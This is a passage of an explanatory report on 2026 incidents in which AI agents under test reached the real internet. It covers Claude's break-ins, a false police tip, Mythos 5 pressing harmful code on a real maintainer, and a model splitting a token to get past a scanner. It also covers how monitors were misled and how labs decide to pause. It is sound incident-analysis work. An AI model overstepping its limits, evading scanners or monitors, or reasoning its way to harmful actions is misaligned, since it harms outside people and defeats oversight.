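The number of real cases the search missed is harder to estimate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time, so the result is somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search, and an unfamiliar kind of break-in might be harder to recognise. The company could measure how often the search misses cases by having someone outside the search team hide invented break-ins among the records.

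Using Claude to review Claude also carries a risk. Anthropic separately tested one of its regular monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the record of the malicious package incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reviewer in the large search found this incident, but similar reasoning in other transcripts could have misled it.

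### The false tip and the visa forms

Anthropic next looked for less serious cases, including in tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and published the results on 9 October. In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude used the police department's form to say it might have information.

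Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reproduces the message, in which Claude claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The site marked the message as spam and investigators never saw it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* reports that Claude had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nothing explicitly barred it from submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. If so, this was a mistake rather than misalignment, and a fairly predictable one, since an agent that carries out tasks on random live pages will eventually find a form where a submission has real consequences.

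Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's live website, and the department processed none of them. One dates from May 2026, but accounts differ about the other 19. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts them in August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) say August 2026. The later date seems more likely because both of those outlets also say the single application came first. If it is correct, Claude filed the 19 applications after Anthropic had begun its search.

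Most of the behaviour in the October report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. For example, Mythos 5 had to identify the place in a photograph and tried to check its guesses on a government property map. It could not click on the map as a person would, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
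|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Single visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| Other 19 visa applications | August 2026 (or 2025) | Late September 2026 | 1 to 2 months (or about 13 months) |

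Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, nine days after finding it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Casar, a member of the US Congress, has asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident and tell the people affected.

The tip was harder to find than the break-ins in one respect. Any outside web address is suspicious in a test that is supposed to be sealed, but such addresses are normal in a test that is meant to have internet access, so a reviewer has to judge what each action did. Anthropic sensibly looked for the most serious cases first.

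Its containment was less complete. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search, but some other tests kept using the live internet. It switched off live access for all internal evaluations only in October, and planned to keep it off until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably detect this kind of behaviour. A partial restriction in July, such as letting test agents read web pages but not submit forms, might have prevented the August visa applications without stopping the tests.

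### Whether to search before July

Until July, Anthropic believed that the tests were sealed. If they had been, a search would have found no break-ins. The company had reasons to worry about what a model might do with an open connection, but none of them suggested that a connection was open. It had switched off the usual safeguards for these tests, it had already seen Mythos Preview search for users' credentials, and Alibaba's researchers had published their account of ROME.

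OpenAI's disclosure was evidence that Anthropic might have an undiscovered break-in too, because AI companies build their tests in similar ways and may share the same weaknesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the industry's sandboxes are either generally sound or generally leaky. Any one company has a 0.5% chance of an undiscovered break-in if they are sound and a 30% chance if they are leaky. An engineer who thinks there is a 3% chance that they are leaky should put the probability of a break-in at their own company at about 1.4%. If another company then confirms a break-in, the engineer should raise the probability that sandboxes are leaky to about 65% and the probability of a break-in at their own company to about 20%.

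If reviewing each run costs $1, the July search costs about $141,000. With a 70% chance of finding a break-in and $10 million of avoidable loss, the investigation threshold is about 2%. The probability of a break-in was just below this threshold before OpenAI's disclosure, so the search was not quite worth making, but afterwards it was about ten times the threshold. The earlier result is sensitive to the probability given to the leaky case, because raising it from 3% to 6% would have made the search just worthwhile.

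The comparison with OpenAI was useful even though the two failures had different causes. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in a package store, whereas Claude used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic's search succeeded because it covered internet access by any route, while a search for attacks on package stores would have found nothing.

Anthropic could also have run a much cheaper check by trying to load a public website from inside each test environment. Suppose this costs $5,000 and has a 90% chance of finding an open connection. It cannot reveal past break-ins, so assume it averts only half the loss, or $5 million. The threshold is then about 0.11%, far below the 1.4% that the engineer would have estimated before OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. So although Anthropic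 can fairly easily defend not searching old transcripts before July, it can't easily defend not testing the connections.

### Finding nothing and not having looked

Other organisations also had reason to check their old tests. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the internet in a misconfigured test at Irregular. The name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that it has fixed the problems and is continuing its audit. On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed an incident from one of its tests of Mythos 5. In September, Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model.

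METR is the main example of an organisation that looked and found nothing. In a post about its own security, METR (2026) said it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations, and it promised more detail. The post doesn't give the number of transcripts or the method, so readers can't tell how much the result should reassure them.

As with OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, that depends on the chance, *s*, that the search would have found a real break-in. If the search never reports a break-in that did not happen, then after it finds nothing,

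odds of a hidden break-in = odds before × (1 − s)

Suppose an organisation starts with a 10% probability of a hidden break-in. An unsuccessful search lowers the probability to about 1.1% if *s* is 90%, but only to about 5.3% if *s* is 50%. If the organisation has not searched, *s* is zero and the probability stays at 10%. The organisation could truthfully say "We have no evidence of a break-in" in all three cases.

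For a search like Anthropic's, *s* is the product of three chances: that the records searched include the incident, that the first scan flags it, and that the reviewer recognises it. If these are 90%, 95% and 80%, *s* is about 68%. Anthropic's July search missed the January break-in because the records searched didn't include it, so a better reviewer would not have helped. The gap came to light because METR asked for a full set of transcripts, which is a good argument for having outsiders request the records.

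The absence of complaints from victims is also weak evidence. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records, marked as spam, but did not know about it until Anthropic told them. METR's staff similarly failed to notice an ordinary theft in March 2026, when attackers stole a key to one of its accounts and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. They missed it partly because they were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages. The account also had no spending limit.

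### A classifier that was not running

Anthropic found a more serious example of misleading silence in its own monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to catch dangerous biological requests did not run on conversations with contractors giving feedback on the company's models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an online commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal testing had turned off both blocking and logging of dangerous requests.

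The lack of alerts was not evidence that contractors were behaving well. The formula for searches applies to alarms too, except that *s* also depends on whether the alarm is on. If a classifier that catches 95% of misuse raises no alert, the odds of hidden misuse fall twentyfold. But if there is a 10% chance that the classifier is switched off, they fall only about sevenfold, and at most tenfold even if it catches all misuse when it is on.

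The complete absence of alerts should have been suspicious. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one conversation in a million would have produced about 133 false alarms over the period. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, and it flagged some as high-risk. Staff read 62 of these, excluding deliberate tests, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. A working classifier would probably have raised some alerts too, but staff would have noticed their absence only if they counted contractor alerts separately. Anthropic had left the contractor platform out of the assessment in its February 2026 risk report, so that review was unlikely to prompt a separate count.

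Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, running without the biological classifiers that would have blocked dangerous requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, so the weakness was in detection rather than response.

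An alarm can also work properly and still miss a problem that it wasn't designed to measure. In a safety experiment described in the same risk report, several Claude agents were trying to make training data that looked harmless but would cause a model to misbehave. One agent decided to stop looking for new techniques and recorded the decision in a shared notebook, and others followed its example. The automatic scores still looked normal because they measured the data, not whether the agents were following instructions. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

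The online commentary recommends regularly testing an alarm with something it should catch. Planting a biological request each week could have exposed the contractor fault within days of it appearing in May 2025. The request would have had to go through the contractor platform, like a real one, because the classifier worked and would have passed any test staff ran on it directly.

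## What replaying the Mythos 5 incident revealed

Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins months after they happened, but UK AISI caught Claude Mythos 5 targeting a real software project while the test was still running. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of why the model had done it on 23 October 2026, almost three months later.

### The July test

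In late July, AISI ran capture-the-flag hacking exercises, of the kind Anthropic uses, 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

In one run, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It submitted harmful code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

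AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Those nine runs are not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

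AISI found no harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. The tests began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was still running them without tighter internet controls or live monitoring. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

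### Three explanations for one transcript

The August report did not settle what caused the attack. It might have been a rare accident, made more likely by a faulty test. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

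Mythos 5 might instead have believed that the maintainer was simulated, or it might have been willing to go ahead despite knowing that it could harm someone.

The transcript has evidence for both. Early on, Mythos 5 rejected one approach because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later, while still carrying out the attack, it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine." (GitHub is a website where programmers share code.) iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had also concluded that GitHub was real, yet treated the developers as part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. These two beliefs can be consistent, since the designers of an exercise could have created a fictional programmer on a real website.

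The three explanations call for different remedies. If the attack was an accident, repairing the prompt might be enough. If the model sincerely believed that the target was simulated, testers could tell it more clearly which people and systems were real. If the model was willing to harm people, the fault would be in the model itself and would carry over into its other work. Rereading the transcript could not settle which explanation was correct.

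### Restarting the model before the attack

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. In *replay*, researchers cut a stored transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it does the same thing. They can then change one fact in the transcript and run it again to see whether that fact affects the rate. Anthropic had already used edited transcripts to study the malicious package that Mythos 5 published in another test.

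Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. The attack was therefore not a fluke once Mythos 5 had reached that point. If it happened only once in 20 attempts from there, a large set of replays would have shown a rate near 5%.

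The 83% says much less about how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh run, because

overall rate = chance of reaching the point × chance of attacking from there

and replay measures only the second factor. In the original test, Mythos 5 attacked the project in 1 of 43 runs, or about 2%. A single case is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.1% to 12%, even if the runs were independent.

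Replay can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model reaches such a point in 2% of runs and then attacks 83% of the time, while another reaches it in 20% of runs and then attacks 13% of the time. The first looks far worse in replay, but it attacks in 1.7% of all runs, compared with 2.6% for the second. These figures are invented, and nobody has published how often any of the models actually reaches such a point.

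### Telling the model that the target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's own replays, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the harmful code. When an agent's record of a long task outgrows what the model can take in, software replaces the record with a summary and the model continues from that. The researchers edited this summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

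They then either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Another program simulated the responses to Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after about four edits, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it continue without questioning it, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

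This rules out a simple lack of information, at least from that point onwards, because the model had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion when asked. A ban did change its behaviour, stopping 22 of the 25 attacks. With only 25 samples, though, the true rate of attack under the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. In the shutdown experiments, explicit instructions about priorities also worked where vaguer ones had not.

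The edits are an imperfect test of obedience because they appeared in what looked like the model's own notes rather than in an instruction from its user, and parts of the edited summary contradicted one another. A person who found "this man is unconnected with the exercise" among their notes for attacking him might also wonder which note was out of date. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a task would often come in the system prompt or the user's message. Repeating the replays with the ban in one of those places would take little extra work.

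According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers.

### Sincere belief or convenient excuse

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence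 didn't support this.

The invalid arguments that the investigators found all supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this *motivated reasoning* and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

The one-sidedness is suggestive, but the test was biased towards finding it. The maintainer was real, so researchers looking for bad arguments would notice those for the wrong answer more easily than those for the right one. In a stronger test, researchers could give Mythos 5 similar evidence in a task where it gets credit only if the person is real. A merely confused model should still call people simulated, but one that reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task should start calling them real.

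Even motivated reasoning can be sincere, because people who talk themselves into something usually end up believing it. Mythos 5 answered the direct questions in separate continuations, so its answers show what it could work out when asked, not what it had considered while attacking. In AISI's replays, the chain of thought mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the rest, the models may never have considered such harm.

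The original attack is therefore hard to classify as misalignment or as a mistake, though the distinction would have made no difference to the person receiving the code. The model's remark that the consequences were "genuine" suggests misalignment, but it also believed that the developers were part of the exercise, which suggests a mistake. The three replays in which it attacked despite an explicit ban are harder to excuse.

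Mythos 5 wrongly called its target simulated in the July test, but the same claim would have been true in the replays, which complicates the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it suspected a simulation too often. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, given that Mythos 5 said this in July while dealing with a real person.

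### A hundred other scenarios

To see whether the problem went beyond one transcript, AISI created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and gave them to eight models. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason in its chain of thought.

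| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
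| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This is much better evidence of a stable tendency than any number of replays from one point, because the scenarios vary and the models have to reach the attack themselves. But the 60% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, since every scenario was a hacking exercise in which the obvious routes had already failed.

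The two methods gave very different results for GPT-5.5. It never tried to deliver harmful code in the new scenarios, but it frequently attacked in AISI's replays, where it took over a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. Its lack of attempts in the new scenarios is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave up when the attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

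The improvement in Anthropic's later models is also uncertain. Those models suspected they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test could behave differently in real use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from a real improvement. Astra's 32%, by contrast, may be too high. In 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have been readier to attack because it thought nobody could be hurt.

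### Decisions before and after the October analyses

Before it had an explanation, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was right to act first because, as at Alibaba, tighter controls work whatever the cause, so the later analyses had almost no value for that decision.

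They matter more for decisions about the models. If Mythos 5 had simply lacked information, Anthropic could have concentrated on describing more clearly what is real. AISI's edits suggest that clearer descriptions would do little once an attack is under way, and that Anthropic needs to make the model more willing to abandon a plan when it finds evidence of harm. The more immediate lesson is for operators, who should state forbidden actions outright but not expect this to replace a technical barrier.

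The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true of an attack this blatant, but in the malicious package incident, the model's claims about a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A monitor should therefore judge the model's actions separately from its account of them.

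AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. They are giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

The deeper work was worth doing, mainly because it turned one alarming transcript into evidence about eight models. It came too late to guide the original training of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which AISI was already testing, although Anthropic may have used earlier findings. It also doesn't show how often agents get as far as considering such an attack, which is the number an operator most needs when deciding whether to give an agent open internet access for a long job. More replays can't provide that number, but old records might, and by August AISI had already scanned about 40,000 transcripts from its past tests.

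## How laboratories decide what to investigate

Mythos 5's attack on a real programmer clearly deserved an investigation. Most of a laboratory's choices concern much milder behaviour, and a monitoring program often screens transcripts before any person sees them. OpenAI has published some counts from its monitoring and an explicit rule about pausing. Outsiders have to infer much of the rest from what laboratories did when something went wrong.

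### What OpenAI's alert counts reveal

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from five months of monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The monitor covered tens of millions of transcripts and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. It sent no alerts of the highest severity.

OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts come to about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. If there were 30 million transcripts, about 1 in 30,000 produced a moderate alert. Transluce found some weakening of a check or review in 0.7% of its own coding sessions, and the same rate at OpenAI would mean 210,000 cases. The two organisations used different definitions, but unless OpenAI's agents behaved about 200 times better, most minor lapses never reached a person as an alert. This is a reasonable way to run a monitor, but it means the number of alerts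 depends on where OpenAI set the cut-off as well as on how its agents behaved.

The count can't show how many real problems the monitor missed. If 270 of the alerts were genuine, the monitor could have caught 90% of 300 problems or 10% of 2,700. Reading a small random sample of unflagged transcripts probably wouldn't reveal which is true, just as it probably would have missed Anthropic's break-ins. It is more efficient to read transcripts that scored just below the cut-off, or to plant known problems and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI could supply such a figure by publishing how many of its deliberate tests produced no alert.

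Outside testers have found weaknesses in monitors of this kind. According to METR, in October 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR researcher did similar work inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors that could also see the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models, but this holds only while models do their planning where a monitor can read it.

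The absence of any alert at the highest level is also limited reassurance, because it may reflect only the activity OpenAI was monitoring. That monitoring had concentrated on staff use of coding agents, and the agents that later broke into Hugging Face were in test runs.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

After the breach, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

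Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can make a convincing case that the alarm is wrong. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the hacking test continued because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping it. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1%. That is stricter than the thresholds calculated from the invented figures for the June alert, which were 2.5% for a pause that does little harm and 25% for one that does a lot. But the rule is much easier to follow at three in the morning, because nobody has to estimate how much harm a delay would do.

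The rule could have saved hours on 19 July. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets by 14:43, almost three hours before responders began stopping the test. If the rule had covered that alert, the pause would have been due at 12:33, though staff would still have needed to know which test to stop. OpenAI says it is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. Without such tools, a decision to pause may take hours to carry out.

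The June alert was correct in that the port sweep really happened, but it could also be called false, because responders had traced the sweep to a hacking test instead of an intruder. Staff who used that meaning of "false" could have cleared the alert in minutes and let the agents carry on. The rule would be safer if it required staff to show that no agent had crossed a boundary, rather than to show where the activity came from.

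Frequent false alarms could make the rule unworkable. The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that nearly all severe alerts are false, that staff can clear 90% of them in time, and that each needless pause costs $100,000.

| Severe alerts per month | Hours spent by each person paged, at 30 minutes per alert | Needless pauses | Cost of those pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | $100,000 |
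| 100 | 50 | 10 | $1 million |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | $10 million |

A company might accept the first row and perhaps the second. In the third row, one person could not answer all the pages, and alarm fatigue would probably weaken the rule before anybody formally changed it, because tired staff would start treating "probably false" as conclusive. Judging by the March figures, coding agents alone would seldom trigger a page. Hacking tests are likely to trigger many more, since agents in them are supposed to attack things.

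Better alerts and less disruptive pauses both help. After its own security incidents, METR widened its monitoring while working to eliminate "noise" alerts. A laboratory could also start with a partial response, such as cutting off an agent's network access while saving its work, so that a false alarm wastes an hour instead of three days.

According to OpenAI's report, a person still decides whether to pause, and the company was only working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. Fortune (2026), however, describes the pause as automatic. The difference matters most at night, or if the person on call is also responsible for finishing the test.

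OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, based on the company's own retrospective test. The scope of the independent investigators' work did not include confirming this claim. Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. OpenAI doesn't say how many pages the monitor would have sent about harmless runs in the same week, so readers can't tell whether it would have singled out the dangerous activity or paged staff all day.

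### Pausing a model after several incidents

OpenAI had paused one of its models for misbehaving before it adopted the rule. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had given to a limited number of its staff.

In one internal OpenAI evaluation, a model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only on the company's Slack. The task came from a public benchmark, whose own instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own benchmark entries.

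In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them later, so that the scanner never read the whole token. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access because of "incidents like these". It doesn't say how many incidents or what level of harm led to the decision, so the decision looks like a judgement about an accumulating pattern. That judgement seems sound because, although the GitHub posting did little damage, a model that spends an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox will probably do so again on other tasks.

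OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

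The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after deciding that the alarm was false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, so OpenAI can use a sensitive monitor. The user also knows better than a security officer what the task was. But the user wants the task finished, and so is poorly placed to judge whether an agent took a forbidden shortcut to finish it. The user could reasonably decide about minor interruptions, while somebody else decides about attempts to leave the sandbox.

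A laboratory can learn a lesson in one part of its business without applying it in another. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It said it had not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That could still be true, because the statement was about staff use of one model under a new monitor, and the attack came from evaluations.

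### Practice at other laboratories

Anthropic's actions in 2026 partly resemble OpenAI's new rule. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped cyber tests and also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring. Anthropic therefore required evidence of safety before restarting at least those environments. Fortune adds that Anthropic has built an alerting tool similar to OpenAI's.

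It is less clear what would have led Anthropic to start looking. Anthropic says it detected the open internet connection through "additional evaluation monitoring", but this came after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since a later routine check might have found them. But the April break-in went unnoticed for three months, which is good evidence that no existing alarm was likely to detect it quickly.

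Companies' published safety policies are only a partial guide to which surprising behaviours to investigate. The policies listed by METR, including those of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, contain commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks, but staff may still have to decide for themselves whether a strange transcript deserves a week's work. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog on security, hacking isn't one of the four threats in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and has no threshold there, although it was the main reason for changes in the company's August risk report. An engineer consulting the policy about a hacking anomaly would therefore have found no rating for its seriousness.

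The available evidence on Google is indirect. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter piece, reports that in early 2026 METR knew of no company with strict human-oversight requirements for its internal agents, and Google was among the companies METR had studied. UK AISI's conduct in July is easier to judge. It stopped every run within an hour of an alert and worked out the cause afterwards, which is roughly what OpenAI now expects of its own staff.

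In practice, laboratories often began deep investigations in response to outside events. Anthropic investigated its servers after weeks of user complaints, and its old transcripts after another company's scandal. Users' complaints about tone also led OpenAI to discover the goblins. This pattern may partly reflect what gets publicised, because the public rarely hears of an anomaly that a laboratory noticed, investigated and fixed by itself. But if the pattern is real, laboratories will tend to be slowest to start investigating harmful behaviour that outsiders can't see.

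### When the early signs are mild

OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. It also plans similar levels for reinforcement learning, where the response might be to contain the problem immediately or to correct it during training or before the next run.

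These triggers would have worked well in May. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, which would count as an attempt to get round a boundary. The note of 12 May asking other agents for a file would count as unauthorised coordination. But OpenAI wrote the list after the breach, so it naturally fits. An agent had already written a file to the store on 20 April, which none of the examples clearly covers. The first sign of the next serious problem may be an equally dull event that isn't on any list.

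Severity is also hard to judge from one event. One of the low-severity actions the long-horizon monitor missed was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out and did nothing. Another time, the model logged in to several of its user's other computing environments without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Neither action caused harm, but a scale based on damage gives a low score to any dangerous action that fails. Scoring actions by what they would have done if they had worked gives earlier warning, though with more false alarms.

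Simple counts can also mislead. When OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more significant kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A manager watching the total would have seen nothing unusual, and one who received only the severe cases might have missed the trend until it was well advanced. Plotting the number of cases at each severity level over time would have revealed it, if somebody had graded the mild cases too.

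No team can read every mild alert, but a small random sample can catch a problem that causes many of them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 mild alerts in a month, 60 of which share an unknown cause. If staff read a random 5%, or 50 alerts, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 60 and an 81% chance of seeing at least two. They may not recognise the connection. Grouping alerts by the server, tool or task involved before sampling would help, since three odd notes in one package store are more interesting than three unrelated oddities.

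### METR's proposal for deep investigations

In a post on 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies record all incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR would like independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

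METR wants an investigation to answer questions about both the misbehaviour and its cause. Questions about the misbehaviour include which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning developed. METR also wants to know whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Questions about the cause include whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy would deal with the source.

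Investigators need different kinds of access for different questions.

| Access that METR recommends | What it would help investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What happened, and in what order |
| Permission to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs, and how far it would go in similar situations |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew, and which safeguards were on |
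| Software searches of the training data | How often similar incidents occurred during training |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Whether that data caused the behaviour |

Removing training data to test whether it caused a behaviour is likely to be by far the most expensive method, because it means retraining at least part of a model. A company should do it only if it would act on the answer. If it has already decided to discard the data, proving that the data caused the behaviour may be worth little to the company, though other laboratories with similar data could still benefit.

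The Hugging Face investigation covered the first group of questions much better than the second. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts, experiments and help from staff, but their scope excluded the earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI itself analysed what its training had rewarded. Its analysis is detailed and sometimes unflattering to the company, but outsiders have not checked it in the way METR recommends.

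METR's plan depends on somebody correctly choosing "the most serious" incidents, so it can miss problems whose early signs are mild. Recording every incident partly solves this, because an investigator can later connect events that seemed trivial when they happened. This works only if staff also record the events they dismissed.

### What an investigation costs

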